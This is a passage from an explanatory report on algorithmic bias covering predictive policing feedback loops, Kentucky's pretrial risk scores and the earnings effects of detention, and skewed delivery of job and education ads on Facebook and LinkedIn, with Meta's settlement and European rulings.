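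Critics objected that PredPol did not forecast drug crime and that people don't always use drugs at home. In *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, published by the human-rights research group HRDAG, Lum replied that about 65% of the incidents involved possession, which is more likely than dealing to happen near home. Lum also argued that the loop would appear even if the starting data were perfect, since the extra crimes found in targeted places would soon make the data unrepresentative. Lum is right about the direction of the effect, but as the urn model shows, its size depends heavily on how many records come from patrols, and drug crime is close to the worst case.

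Journalists later obtained predictions that PredPol had sent to police. The Markup's *Crime Prediction Software Promised to Be Free of Biases* (2021) found that the software was more likely to target areas with fewer white residents, and that it also targeted poorer areas more. A feedback loop could produce this pattern, but so could a difference in reported crime that predated the software.

There is a historical reason to expect such differences. In the National Academies' *Key Considerations for Predictive Policing Technologies* (2025), the law professor Rashida Richardson argues that segregation, including redlining, concentrated social problems in poorer non-white neighbourhoods, which then attracted more police. An area on a map can therefore stand in for race even when the software has no data on race.

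### The Los Angeles trial

The best-known field evidence comes from three divisions of the Los Angeles Police Department between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day officers received a map of 20 boxes. Days were randomly assigned to use boxes chosen by either PredPol's algorithm or a police analyst, and the officers did not know which. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) compared arrests on the two kinds of day.

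| | Analyst's boxes | Algorithm's boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Arrests across the three divisions | 5,470 | 5,325 |
| … of Black people | 41% | 41% |
| … of Latino people | 45% | 46% |
| … of white people | 14% | 13% |
| Arrests inside the boxes | 169 | 326 |
| … of Black people | 49% | 56% |
| … of Latino people | 40% | 34% |
| … of white people | 12% | 10% |
| Arrests per 100 crimes inside the boxes | 10 | 9 |

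(The figures add up the three divisions and allow for one division having fewer algorithm days.)

Across the divisions, the racial make-up of arrests was almost identical on algorithm days and control days. Inside the boxes, arrests nearly doubled on algorithm days. Brantingham and colleagues attribute this to the algorithm better identifying places with more crime, since arrests per crime did not rise. The Black share of arrests inside the boxes was 7 percentage points higher on algorithm days, but the numbers are so small that the difference could easily be chance. The trial's evidence is therefore fairly good for the divisions as a whole but much weaker for the boxes.

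The study by Brantingham and colleagues compared an algorithm with human analysts and had no benchmark for fair policing. If analysts already sent patrols to the wrong places, an algorithm that did the same would pass the test. The researchers acknowledge that their study can't show whether arrests were biased to begin with. They also limit their conclusion to software that uses reported property crimes, and say that pessimism may be justified if police feed in arrests or offences that officers have discretion over.

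The design could not detect a feedback loop either, because the algorithm and the analyst took turns in the same divisions. Each had access to crimes recorded on the other's earlier days, so any distortion that built up would have affected both.

Two of the three researchers, Brantingham and Mohler, had a financial interest in the results. Brantingham and colleagues disclose in the published paper that both are co-founders and directors of PredPol. Randomly assigning the days limits how much this could have affected the results, but independent replication would be more convincing.

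### What patrols do to the record

Patrols can prevent crime as well as discover it, but the urn model includes only discovery. Prevention would shorten an area's record and send later patrols elsewhere. Jabri measured both discovery and prevention using a change in one jurisdiction's settings. On 20 November 2019, its police added home and commercial burglaries to the crimes that PredPol used for daytime forecasts. Officers then received a new list of boxes, but the software kept computing the old list in the background. Jabri could therefore compare boxes on the old list before the change, when officers received it, with boxes on that list after the change, when they did not. The comparison adjusted for each box's recent crimes and for boxes that appeared on both lists.

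| Per 1,000 boxes in a shift | Average in PredPol boxes | Effect of sending the box to officers |
|---|---|---|
| Serious property and violent crimes | 9.3 | −2.9 |
| Calls about shots fired | 0.5 | +0.6 |
| Traffic incidents | 1.7 | +0.8 |

Serious crime fell by about 30%, with no sign that it moved to neighbouring boxes. The estimate is imprecise and also consistent with a fall close to zero. The evidence for an increase in traffic incidents is only suggestive. Calls about gunfire may have risen because officers were there to hear shots, or because residents were more willing to call when police were nearby.

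The direction of the feedback therefore depends on the type of crime. When a patrol deters a burglary, the box's predicted risk falls and the software tends to send officers elsewhere. When a patrol leads to an extra report of gunfire, the predicted risk rises and the software tends to send officers back. PredPol used both kinds of record here, and the fall in serious crime was several times larger than the rise in calls, so the loop probably corrected itself on balance. Traffic incidents would have pushed the loop towards reinforcing itself, but the jurisdiction did not feed them into the software.

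Jabri also found that the patrols widened racial gaps in some arrests, to the disadvantage of Black residents. Compared with what would have happened without the patrols, arrests of white people for serious violence fell in the boxes and the blocks around them, while arrests of Black people did not. Traffic arrests of Black people rose inside the boxes, with no clear change for white or Hispanic people.

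This result and the Los Angeles one can both be true because the two studies answer different questions. The Los Angeles study compared two ways of choosing boxes, and officers patrolled the boxes under both. Jabri compared boxes that officers were told to patrol with similar boxes that they weren't. An algorithm could be no more biased than an analyst even if the extra patrols directed by either one widened racial gaps. Jabri's evidence comes from one unnamed jurisdiction and shows only which boxes officers were assigned, not where they went.

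### Simulated patrols in Baltimore

Neither field study lasted long enough to show the long-run effects of repeated forecasts. Semsar and colleagues simulated 300 days of patrols in Baltimore, starting in January 2019, using the city's real crime records. They compared PredPol's algorithm with two kinds of hot-spot map, an older method that marks where crimes have clustered. One kind used the past month's crimes and the other used about a year's.

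They tried eight settings, combining 40 or 400 officers, reports from the public or none, and records of either all crimes or only aggravated assaults. Each officer in a neighbourhood had a 50% chance of detecting any crime there. The program then added the detected crimes to the record for the next day.

PredPol detected the largest share of crimes on average in seven of the eight settings. In six, it also had the smallest average gap between Black and white neighbourhoods in police numbers relative to crime. But inequality tended to grow over time, as the next table shows.

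| Settings, out of eight, in which the gap grew | PredPol | One-month map | One-year map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police numbers across all neighbourhoods | 8 | 6 | 3 |
| Police relative to crime, Black and white neighbourhoods | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Average share of police, Black and white neighbourhoods | 4 | 2 | 2 |

A city that chose its method from a short trial might therefore pick PredPol and regret it if the growth continued. Some of the shrinking gaps may also be temporary. Where a racial gap shrank, patrols started out concentrated in one group's neighbourhoods and drifted towards the other's. In a longer simulation, they could drift past equality and open a gap in the other direction, as in the last column of the urn table.

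Patrols moved towards Black neighbourhoods when PredPol used only aggravated assaults, but towards white neighbourhoods in most settings when it used all crimes. Lum and Isaac's result for Oakland drug crime therefore does not show which group such software will target in general.

The Baltimore simulations leave out deterrence, which Jabri found to be the larger effect. They also assume that every crime was recorded and that residents report crime equally often everywhere. They probably overstate the growth in the gaps for crimes that patrols prevent, and could overstate or understate it for crimes that some neighbourhoods report less often.

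### Where the software is now

Police have largely stopped buying stand-alone products like PredPol. According to the R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing Part 6* (2026), Los Angeles dropped it in 2020, after the police department's inspector general found too little data to show that it reduced crime. Santa Cruz, California, where the company began, banned predictive policing the same year. PredPol renamed itself Geolitica, and the gunshot-detector company SoundThinking later took over its customers and now sells prediction as part of a larger package. The European Union has banned forecasts of criminal behaviour that rely on profiling individuals, but PredPol mapped places and did not profile individuals.

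Speakers at the National Academies workshop said that police now commonly build crime forecasting into everyday systems, and expected them to combine it with licence-plate readers, video analysis and gunshot sensors. These devices can record only what happens where police install them, so software that used their records to choose where to install the next ones could create the same feedback loop.

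### From patrols to pay

None of these studies measures anyone's later income. The simulations track patrols and crime records, which are the second and fourth links in the chain. The Los Angeles trial and Jabri's study also cover arrests, but they don't follow the people arrested. Multiplying the extra arrests by the wage losses that Agan and colleagues found after a first criminal charge would overstate the harm, since the charge itself caused only part of those losses.

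Extra patrols do not necessarily increase total arrests. In Los Angeles, arrests inside the boxes nearly doubled, but the total across the divisions did not rise, so the algorithm may have changed where police made arrests more than how many they made. Residents also gain if patrols prevent burglaries and robberies, so it is uncertain whether patrols raise or lower a neighbourhood's income. To measure the effect, researchers would need to link each day's boxes to residents' tax records, including those of people who were never arrested. For people who were arrested, the effect on their income could depend heavily on whether a court then kept them in jail.

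## Risk scores, jail and later earnings

An arrested person in the United States usually sees a judge within two days. The judge can release the person on a promise to return, add conditions such as drug testing, set bail, or refuse release. Bail is a deposit that defendants mostly get back if they come to court. People who can't pay it stay in jail, even though they haven't been convicted. Hearings last from a few seconds to a few minutes. Many judges now see a score that predicts whether the defendant will miss court or be arrested again.

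*The Economic Costs of Pretrial Detention* (Dobbie and Yang, 2021) reports that in the 75 largest counties in 2009, 39% of Black felony defendants and 31% of white ones stayed in jail for their whole case. Differences in charges and records may explain some of this, but gaps also exist between similar Black and white defendants, and their size varies by county. Harris County, Texas, was 34% more likely to detain a Black defendant than a similar white one, while Baltimore County, Maryland, was 1% less likely.

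### Kentucky's twelve questions

Kentucky has scored defendants since 1976. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) describes the version used from March 2011 to July 2013, which had twelve yes-or-no questions. A new charge while another case was pending added 7 points, a past misdemeanour conviction added 2 and a past felony conviction added 1. Judges saw a defendant's risk level but not the score. Scores up to 5 counted as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 to 24 as high.

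A single point could therefore matter a great deal. A defendant with a pending case (7), a missed court date (2), a misdemeanour conviction (2) and a history of drug abuse (2) scored 13, which was moderate risk. Also missing a hearing for a criminal traffic offence added one point, which made the defendant high risk. None of the questions was about race, but pending cases and convictions depend partly on where police patrol.

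In June 2011 a new law recommended that judges set no money bail for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants. The risk scoring stayed the same, so Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, could separate the effect of a recommendation from that of a prediction. Before the law, judges released 31% of low-risk and moderate-risk defendants without money bail. After it, that share rose by 15 percentage points compared with high-risk defendants, who got no recommendation. Judges still went against the recommendation in roughly half of cases.

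Albright also compared defendants on either side of the cut-off. After the law, those who scored 13 were 12.7 percentage points more likely to avoid money bail than those who scored 14. Before the law, the difference was 6.5 points, which came from the "high risk" label and a jump in felony convictions at the cut-off. Subtracting this earlier difference leaves 6.2 points for the recommendation, on a base of 16%. Some judges may have started using the scores only when the law required it. Allowing for that, Albright estimates that the recommendation raised lenient decisions by 30 to 40% in these borderline cases.

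Selective labels may explain why a recommendation would matter so much, since a judge's mistake comes to light only if the defendant was released. Albright argues that a recommendation makes release less risky for judges because the legislature shares the blame. Lenient decisions also rose by about 15 points for people facing minor charges with no risk factors, which supports this argument because their label gave judges no new information.

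These results concern bail conditions, not detention, since some people pay bail and go home. According to The Intercept (2020), more than half of the early improvement had disappeared by the start of 2016.

Judges can also add bias that is not in the score. The Intercept describes a 2019 study that found Kentucky judges were more likely to override a moderate score and set cash bail if the defendant was Black. The legal scholar Megan Stevenson told the outlet that judges read "moderate" as low risk for white defendants and as higher risk for Black ones. An audit of Kentucky's formula alone would have missed this difference. In a brief on reforms in Kentucky and Virginia, Stevenson and Doleac (2018) conclude that the effects of risk scores depend crucially on how judges use them.

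### Measuring bias among people nobody released

To test whether judges meet the equal opportunity standard, a researcher needs to know how many jailed defendants would have behaved well if released. David Arnold, Will Dobbie and Peter Hull estimate this from the fact that courts assign cases to judges almost at random, so strict and lenient judges see similar defendants.

Suppose that when judges release 60% of a group's defendants, 14% of those released miss court or are rearrested, and that when judges release 80%, 17% do. If the rate keeps rising in a straight line, it would reach 20% for a judge who releases everyone. About 80 of every 100 defendants in the group would therefore attend court and avoid rearrest if released. A judge who releases 60 of the 100, with 14% of them missing court or being rearrested, frees about 52 of those 80, or 65%. Researchers can repeat the calculation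 for another group to see whether the judge frees the same share of its members who would attend court and avoid rearrest.

The method works best when some judges release nearly everyone, because the line then has to be extended only a short way. Dobbie and Yang report that studies of this kind attribute racial gaps in release to both racial bias and statistical discrimination, the use of a person's race to predict risk.

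### Strict and lenient judges

The same random assignment can show what detention does to people. Dobbie, Goldin and Yang (2016), in *The Effects of Pre-Trial Detention on Conviction, Future Crime, and Employment*, compared defendants who drew strict and lenient bail judges:

effect of detention = difference in later outcomes / difference in detention rates.

If a strict judge detains 50% of defendants and a lenient one detains 40%, and 35% of the strict judge's defendants later have jobs compared with 36% of the lenient judge's, detention lowers employment by an estimated 10 percentage points. This is the 1-point difference in employment divided by the 10-point difference in detention. The estimate applies only to marginal defendants, whom some judges would detain and others release, and who made up about 13% of defendants. It also assumes that a strict judge detains everyone a lenient judge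 would, plus some others.

The researchers matched more than 300,000 defendants arrested in Miami and Philadelphia between 2007 and 2014 with their tax records. Detention here means at least three days in jail. The table gives Dobbie and Yang's summary of the results, with ranges calculated from their standard errors. The earned income tax credit is a payment to low-paid workers.

| Three to four years after arrest | Average for detained people | Effect of detention | 95% range |
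|---|---|---|---|
| Has a formal job | 37.8% | −9.4 points | −20.6 to +1.8 |
| Yearly earnings | $5,887 | −$948 | −$3,159 to +$1,263 |
| Yearly unemployment benefit | $245 | −$293 | −$671 to +$85 |
| Receives the tax credit | 23.3% | −10.5 points | −20.1 to −0.9 |
| Yearly tax credit | $357 | −$209 | −$458 to +$40 |

Only the fall in the share receiving the tax credit is clearly distinguishable from zero. Dobbie, Goldin and Yang called their evidence on employment "suggestive". They have firmer evidence that detention made people more likely to be convicted, mainly because more of them pleaded guilty. Defendants in jail have a weaker bargaining position, since a plea can be the quickest way out.

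The three dollar amounts add up to a loss of $1,450 a year. To estimate the lifetime loss, Dobbie and Yang assumed that the yearly loss stays the same from age 34 until the end of a working life, and they discounted future money by 3% a year. The total is about 20 times the yearly loss, or $29,000.

They warn that the underlying estimates contain considerable noise. The total also assumes that the yearly loss doesn't fade, which means setting persistence at 1 in the accumulation formula. Nobody has tested this assumption, since the tax records cover only the first few years. The next table keeps the $1,450 loss for the first year and lets it fade after that.

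| Yearly persistence of the loss | Lifetime loss |
|---|---|
| 1 | $29,000 |
| 0.98 | $22,800 |
| 0.9 | $11,000 |
| 0.5 | $2,700 |

### Someone else gets the job

Dobbie and Yang also estimated that abolishing money bail could raise total US income by up to $81 billion a year. They multiplied $29,000 per person by the 2.8 million people a year who might then avoid detention. The economists Conrad Miller and Justin Wolfers responded in *Comments and Discussion*.

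Wolfers objected that abolishing money bail would free many people whom every judge now detains, and the study had no evidence about them. Wolfers also argued that when a former detainee is refused a job, somebody else usually gets it, so detention, like a shared hiring score, would mostly change who works rather than how many people work. On this view, the effect on total employment lies between zero and the estimate from comparing judges.

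Dobbie and Yang had tried to measure these knock-on effects by comparing 24 large counties. Employment fell by about 2 percentage points more in counties where detention rates rose by 10 points more. Wolfers calculated that, if this were cause and effect, abolishing money bail would raise employment among people aged 25 to 44 by roughly 4 to 6 points, a change comparable in size to that of the 2008 financial crisis. That is hard to believe, because money bail adds only a week or two in jail for each marginal defendant. Dobbie agreed that the county figures are less reliable than the comparison of judges, but hesitated to accept that the total effect is zero. Another participant, Steven Davis, suggested that people who miss out on training and experience could become permanently less productive, which would lower total output as well.

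Wolfers's argument matters less for inequality than for total income. If courts detain one group more often, its members can lose jobs to the other group while total employment stays the same.

### A year in prison

Prison might do more lasting damage than pretrial detention because it lasts far longer. Garin, Koustas and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Incarceration on Employment, Earnings, and Tax Filing*, tested this with tax records for about half a million people charged with felonies in North Carolina and Ohio. In Ohio they compared defendants who had been randomly assigned to different judges. In North Carolina they used sentencing guidelines, under which one more point of criminal history can mean prison instead of probation.

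A 12-month sentence reduced total earnings over the next five years by about $2,900, or 13%. From the fifth to the ninth year, the loss was no longer detectable. The estimates rule out a fall in wages of more than about $230 a year (5%) and any fall in employment. Results were similar in the two states despite the different methods.

Lost earnings closely tracked time locked up, at about $12 a day. The figure is low because most of these people earned little. Without prison, they would have earned only about $5,000 a year on average, and their earnings would hardly have grown. Yearly income recovers, but lifetime income is lower because people never make up what they lost while in prison.

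An earlier study by Michael Mueller-Smith found large and lasting earnings losses in Texas. Garin and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the study's statistical method, because simpler estimates from the same Texas data showed no significant effect on earnings.

A few days in jail may reduce earnings for years, even though a year in prison does not, because a conviction lowers earnings and detention makes a conviction more likely. In Garin and colleagues' comparison, nearly everyone was convicted, and those who avoided prison mostly got probation, so the study measures the effect of prison on people who would have a criminal record anyway. Another possibility is that the estimated effect of detention is partly chance, since its range includes zero.

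Research by Mueller-Smith and Kevin Schnepel supports the second explanation. They studied diversion, which lets defendants avoid a felony conviction by completing probation. As Miller describes it, borderline defendants served much the same sentence with or without diversion, but those who got it were less likely to be convicted. They later earned substantially more and committed fewer crimes. Miller suggests that employers avoid people with convictions partly for legal reasons. The law bars people with convictions from some jobs, and an employer can be sued for negligent hiring if a worker with a record harms someone.

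### Does the first contact matter most?

Mueller-Smith and Schnepel's result concerns a first felony conviction. If first convictions do most of the harm, a biased score would matter most for people with short criminal records. Dobbie and Yang report that all the estimated effects of detention were larger for people with no offence in the past year. Some of those people had older records, though, so this is only a rough test of whether first contact with the justice system does the most harm.

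Garin and colleagues tested first prison terms directly.

| Effect of a 12-month sentence | Never in prison before | In prison before |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings over five years | −$5,335 (−17%) | −$1,868 (−10%) |
| Yearly earnings, years five to nine | +$281 | +$176 |

In the short run, earnings fell more for people serving a first prison term than for those who had been in prison before, probably because the first group had been earning more, although the difference could be chance. Neither group had a detectable loss later. The long-run estimate for people new to prison is less precise and doesn't rule out a loss of up to about $630 a year, or 11%. Among the small group who had earned over $15,000 a year before their case, the estimated long-run loss was $1,426 a year, or 8%. That could also be chance, and some of these people were still spending time in prison.

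The evidence therefore suggests that a first conviction is more likely than a first prison term to cause lasting harm. This is consistent with the finding that clearing old records does little for employment, if most of the harm comes early. But none of these studies compares a first conviction with a second.

Kentucky's formula also gave extra weight to first convictions. It added 2 points if a defendant had any misdemeanour convictions, so further ones added nothing.

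### From one extra point to earnings

The example below multiplies the links together for 1,000 defendants from one group. It assumes a biased score gives everyone in the group one point too many, and 5% of them should have scored 13.

| Step | Figure used | Where it comes from | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushed from moderate to high risk | 5% | Invented | 50 people |
| Get money bail as a result | 12.7% | Albright, Kentucky | 6.4 people |
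| Stay in jail because of it | 47% | Dobbie and Yang, large counties | 3 people |
| Lose income each year | $1,450 each | Dobbie and Yang, Miami and Philadelphia | about $4,300 in total |

The loss averages about $4 a year across all 1,000 defendants. If it lasted a whole working life, it would total about $29,000 for each of the three people detained and $86 for the average defendant. A small bias in a score can therefore seriously harm a few people while barely changing the average gap between groups.

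The figures come from different places and kinds of case, so the result is only a rough guide to scale. The 12.7% is somewhat too high because it includes the effect of felony convictions at the cut-off. The income loss is the least certain figure and could be zero. Other biases could do more harm than one extra point. If the entire 8-point racial gap in detention were unjustified, which is unlikely, the same yearly loss would average $116 per Black defendant.

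In a similar calculation for prison, Garin and colleagues estimate that ending imprisonment would raise average yearly earnings by $213 for Black men and $51 for white men, compared with a gap in median earnings of about $21,100. The estimate leaves out the effects of arrest, detention and conviction, and the effects on families.

The illustration also covers only one arrest. If one of the three detainees pleads guilty to a first misdemeanour to get out of jail, the conviction adds 2 points to that person's score at any later arrest, twice the original error of 1 point. This is a feature loop, and an audit of the later score would find no error because the conviction is real.

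## Who is shown job and education ads

A platform that shows a job ad mostly to one group can influence who applies before any employer reads a résumé. Unlike rejected borrowers and job applicants, who usually know they were turned down, people who never see the ad don't know what they missed. They also leave no application for an auditor to examine.

Sometimes the advertiser skews who sees an ad, for instance by asking for male viewers only. Facebook and LinkedIn now limit or block that kind of targeting for job ads. But the platform also decides which eligible people see an ad, a step called ad delivery. Researchers have found skewed delivery even when the advertiser targets everyone.

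### How the auction picks viewers

Whenever Facebook has space to show a user an ad, it holds an automatic auction among the ads aimed at that user. As Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination through optimization*, explain, the highest bid doesn't always win. Facebook also considers how likely people are to respond to the ad and how relevant it seems to the user. In simplified form,

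value of showing the ad = bid per click × predicted chance of a click.

Suppose an employer bids $1 per click for a job ad and makes everyone eligible to see it. The table uses invented numbers to show two ways that only men could end up seeing it.

| | Predicted chance of a click | Value of the job ad | Value of the best rival ad | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions differ: men | 2% | 2.0 cents | 1.8 cents | Job ad |
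| Predictions differ: women | 1.5% | 1.5 cents | 1.8 cents | Rival |
| Prices differ: men | 2% | 2.0 cents | 1.8 cents | Job ad |
| Prices differ: women | 2% | 2.0 cents | 2.5 cents | Rival |

In the first case, a difference of half a percentage point in the prediction is enough to hide the ad from every woman. In the second, the platform predicts that women will be just as interested as men, but other advertisers will pay more to reach them. In practice, rival bids vary from user to user, so the skews are less extreme.

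### When women cost more to reach

Lambrecht and Tucker (2018), in *Algorithmic Bias?*, studied an ad for careers in science, technology, engineering and mathematics that ran in 190 countries and was meant to reach men and women equally. According to a summary by the Lazaridis Institute, a Canadian university institute, the algorithm showed the ad to 20% more men than women, and the gap was larger among younger people starting their careers.

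Women were more likely than men to click on the ad when they saw it, so a lack of interest doesn't explain the gap. Lambrecht and Tucker attribute it to price. Advertisers pay more to reach younger women, so an algorithm that tries to get the most views for the money will show the ad to more men, even if no one involved believes that women are unsuited to science.

Ali and colleagues tested this explanation by running the same ad with daily budgets from $1 to $50. Men made up over 55% of the people who saw it at very low budgets, but under 45% at high budgets. An employer with little to spend could therefore reach fewer women than men without knowing it, and the limits on targeting make it hard to correct this by buying a separate ad for women.

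### When the content changes the audience

Predictions of who will click on an ad can also skew who sees it. Ali and colleagues ran job ads with the same targeting and let Facebook look for people likely to click. In the most extreme cases, the audience was 90% male and 72% white for lumber jobs, 85% female for supermarket cashier jobs, and 75% Black for jobs at taxi companies.

Facebook doesn't tell advertisers the race of an ad's viewers, so the researchers inferred it from location. Using North Carolina's voter records, which include race, they targeted white voters in some parts of the state and Black voters in others. About 10% of views came from outside the chosen areas, and the researchers couldn't infer those viewers' race.

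The researchers also tested whether the skew came from people's reactions to an ad or from a prediction Facebook made beforehand. They used pictures that would stereotypically interest men or women, but made them over 98% transparent. People saw a blank white square, but software could still read the image. Facebook still delivered the ads to different mixes of men and women, so at least part of the skew came from software analyzing the picture.

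Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2021), in *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads*, tested whether differences in qualifications could explain who Facebook showed job ads to. They advertised pairs of real jobs that needed similar qualifications, but one job in each pair was at an employer or in an industry with a larger share of women. They ran both ads at the same time to the same audience, so differences in who was online or what rival advertisers paid would affect both equally. The last column shows one of their three LinkedIn runs.

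| Job | Fewer women work at | More women work at | Share of LinkedIn views from women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery driver | Domino's (2%) | Instacart (over 50%) | 49% and 54% |
| Software engineer | Nvidia (19%) | Netflix (35%) | 53% and 53% |
| Sales associate | Leith Automotive (18%) | Reeds Jewelers (62%) | 52% and 46% |

(The Nvidia figure covers all staff and the Netflix figure technical staff. The figures for sales associates are averages for car dealerships and jewellery shops.)

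On Facebook, all nine runs had a statistically significant skew. For example, women made up a larger share of the audience for Netflix's ad than for Nvidia's. On LinkedIn, eight of the nine runs had no clear skew, and the ninth had a barely significant one, in the opposite direction to the skew in the workforce.

The test compares the share of women among the viewers of the two ads, s₁ and s₂:

Z = (s₁ − s₂) / √( s(1 − s)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) ),

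where s is the share of women among all viewers and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of views. A Z above 1.96 or below −1.96 would occur by chance only about one time in twenty. For the delivery drivers in the table, the gap of 5 percentage points comes from 900 views and gives a Z of 1.6. The margin of error on that gap stretches to about 12 points, so a run of this size could miss a moderate skew. LinkedIn also hid the location of 31 to 44% of the views, and the researchers needed the location to infer gender.

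For those ads, Imana and colleagues asked each platform to find people likely to apply. When they instead asked Facebook to reach as many people as possible, the skew shrank but remained in seven of nine runs. An advertiser's request for likely applicants may therefore add to the skew, but it isn't the only cause.

The design rules out differences in qualifications as an explanation, but not differences in interest. More women than men may want to work for Instacart, and Facebook may have predicted that correctly. The experiment can't settle whether accurate predictions of interest would excuse the skew, which is a legal and moral question.

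*Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2024) found that Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, showed for-profit colleges' ads disproportionately to Black users and public colleges' ads disproportionately to white users, even when the targeting was neutral.

### Clicks and the next ad

Platforms use past clicks to predict who will respond to new ads. This creates a feedback loop with selective labels, because a platform only sees how people respond to the ads it shows them.

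Suppose women would click the job ad 2% of the time, not the 1.5% predicted in the auction table. If the best rival ad is always worth 1.8 cents, no woman sees the job ad, so the prediction is never corrected. But if the best rival ad is worth less than 1.5 cents for one woman in ten, 1,000 out of 10,000 women see the job ad. About 20 click instead of the predicted 15, the prediction rises, and more women see the next ad.

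Variation in bids thus provides some accidental exploration, and the error can fade, but only if the platform learns from click rates. If it learned from the total number of clicks, the group that had already seen more ads would look more interested, just as the area with more patrols looks more criminal in the urn model. A feedback loop could also change people's interests. Women who never see engineering ads might lose interest in engineering, which would make a prediction of low interest accurate.

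None of these experiments measured whether the skew grows over time. Ali and colleagues typically stopped their ads after six hours, and Imana and colleagues ran each of theirs for a day at most. Imana and colleagues also generally used a new audience for each experiment, so that the platform couldn't apply what it had learned from the previous one. This made each estimate cleaner but removed the feedback that a study of growth would need. The experiment with transparent pictures showed that skew can exist before anyone reacts to an ad, but that skew could come from either past clicks or a fixed rule.

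### Meta's settlement with the Justice Department

In June 2022 Meta settled a case in which the US government accused it of discriminating in the delivery of housing ads. It paid $115,054, the maximum penalty under the Fair Housing Act, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. More importantly, the settlement required a new Variance Reduction System. While an ad is running, the system compares the mix of people eligible to see it with the mix who actually see it, and adjusts delivery to reduce the difference, or "variance".

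In January 2023 the two sides agreed on targets for the system, with court oversight until 27 June 2026 (U.S. Department of Justice). Meta launched it for housing ads and said it would extend it to US job and credit ads over the following year (Meta statement, reposted by TipRanks). The system doesn't cover education ads.

The consulting firm Guidehouse, which Meta proposed and the Justice Department accepted, checks Meta's compliance reports against the agreed targets. The targets concern the mix of people who see ads, so meeting them wouldn't show that more people from an underserved group had found a home or a job.

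*External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) criticises the settlement's targets. They count views, not the number of different people who see an ad, and they allow Meta to reduce a disparity by showing an ad to fewer people.

| | Views by men | Views by women | Women who saw the ad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any adjustment | 600 | 400 | 400 |
| Show it less to men | 400 | 400 | 400 |
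| Show it again to the same women | 600 | 600 | 400 |

Both adjustments equalize the number of views, but neither increases the number of women who see the ad. The settlement also lets Meta limit the system to small advertisers.

The same evaluation tested Meta's system on real ads. The system reduced variance but raised the cost of reaching each person, so a fixed budget reached fewer people. The researchers designed an alternative method that reached more people in every group at a lower cost than Meta's system. The extra cost therefore results from Meta's design and isn't necessary for equal delivery.

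### Rulings on job and education ads

In February 2025 the Dutch equality body found that Meta had indirectly discriminated by gender in showing job ads to Facebook users in the Netherlands (MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta's policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model*). Indirect discrimination is similar to disparate impact, the legal theory behind the American case against Workday.

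The complaint relied on tests by the campaign group Global Witness, in which Facebook showed ads for mechanics mostly to men and ads for preschool teachers mostly to women. KVIA reports that Meta lost because it failed to show that its algorithm did not discriminate, so the decision depended partly on the burden of proof. In Anadolu Ajansı's *Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi*, a lawyer for the Dutch group that brought the complaint said Meta acknowledged using gender, among other data, to decide who sees which ads. The equality body did not find discrimination by age.

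On 10 October 2025, France's Defender of Rights, an independent watchdog, also ruled that Facebook's system treats users differently by gender and that this is indirect sex discrimination. The watchdog recommended that Meta make its job ads non-discriminatory (NDTV, *Meta Rejects French Rights Watchdog's Ruling Against Algorithm*) and gave it three months to fix the problem. Meta rejected the ruling (Reuters, *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm*, 2025).

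The Equal Rights Center, a civil rights group, accuses Meta of steering for-profit college ads to Black users. In July 2025, Judge Yvonne Williams of the Superior Court in Washington, D.C. let the whole case go ahead in her *Order Denying Defendant's Motion to Dismiss*. At that stage a judge must assume the allegations are true, so the order isn't a finding that Meta discriminated.

Meta mainly defends its system by saying that it shows people the ads most relevant to them. Brody (2025), in *Equal Rights Center v. Meta is the most important tech case*, responds by citing a 1950 Supreme Court decision on segregated railway dining. Under that decision, the railway could not justify refusing to serve a passenger by arguing that, on average, people like him were served. By the same reasoning, a woman who wants to be a mechanic has a complaint even if few other women want that job. Brody used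 to lead the legal team that developed the case against Meta.

### From an ad to a wage

Meta also objected that the complaint contained "zero factual allegations" about how many Black users in the city had received the ads, let alone how many had attended for-profit colleges and done worse in life. The judge answered that the right to sue doesn't depend on the chance of winning. But showing an effect on income would require the facts Meta said were missing.

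| Link | Evidence from these experiments |
|---|---|
| Seeing the ad | Measured by gender and by race |
| Clicking on it | Measured; women clicked more often on the science-careers ad |
| Applying | Not measured |
| Getting the job or college place | Not measured |
| Earning more as a result | Not measured |

The average yearly loss for someone who misses an ad is the product of these later links:

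loss = chance of clicking × chance that a clicker applies × chance that an applicant is hired × chance of not hearing about the job elsewhere × gain in yearly pay.

With invented values of 1%, 20%, 5%, 50% and $5,000, the average loss is 25 cents per person a year. One person in 20,000 loses $5,000 a year and the rest lose nothing. As in Wolfers's argument about detention, the ad probably affects who earns the money more than it affects the total earned.

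A loss that small is almost impossible to detect in earnings data. If yearly earnings typically differ from the average by $30,000, an experiment would need more than 200 billion people in each group to have a good chance of detecting it. People miss many ads, but even if someone missed 200 like this in a year and the losses added up, the average loss would be $50, and the experiment would still need over 5 million people in each group.

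Outside researchers also can't follow the people involved, because platforms give advertisers totals by age, gender or place, not a list of who saw an ad and who was eligible but didn't. A bail study can match defendants to their tax returns because the court has their names. The lack of such a list for ads is the main reason this case has the weakest evidence on income.

There is good evidence that a first job can raise later earnings. On colleges, Scott (2025), in *Behind the Scenes*, cites research that people who attend for-profit colleges often have high debts and later earn less than those who attend nonprofit ones. Scott runs the organisation that is suing Meta. The comparison could also partly reflect differences between the students before they enrolled. Even if the colleges caused the whole difference, the effect of the ads on income would depend on how many people enrolled because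 they saw one.

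## From parents to children

When a lender or employer wrongly turns someone down, that person may have less to spend on their children, who will later apply for loans and jobs themselves. The share of the gap between two groups that parents pass on determines whether it lasts beyond the people who first suffered it. In the accumulation formula, that share is persistence, measured over a generation instead of a year. Theorists have worked out when the gap closes by itself, and economists have measured some of what parents pass on, but nobody has traced a biased algorithm's decisions to the pay of the next generation.

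### A score that mixes talent and wealth

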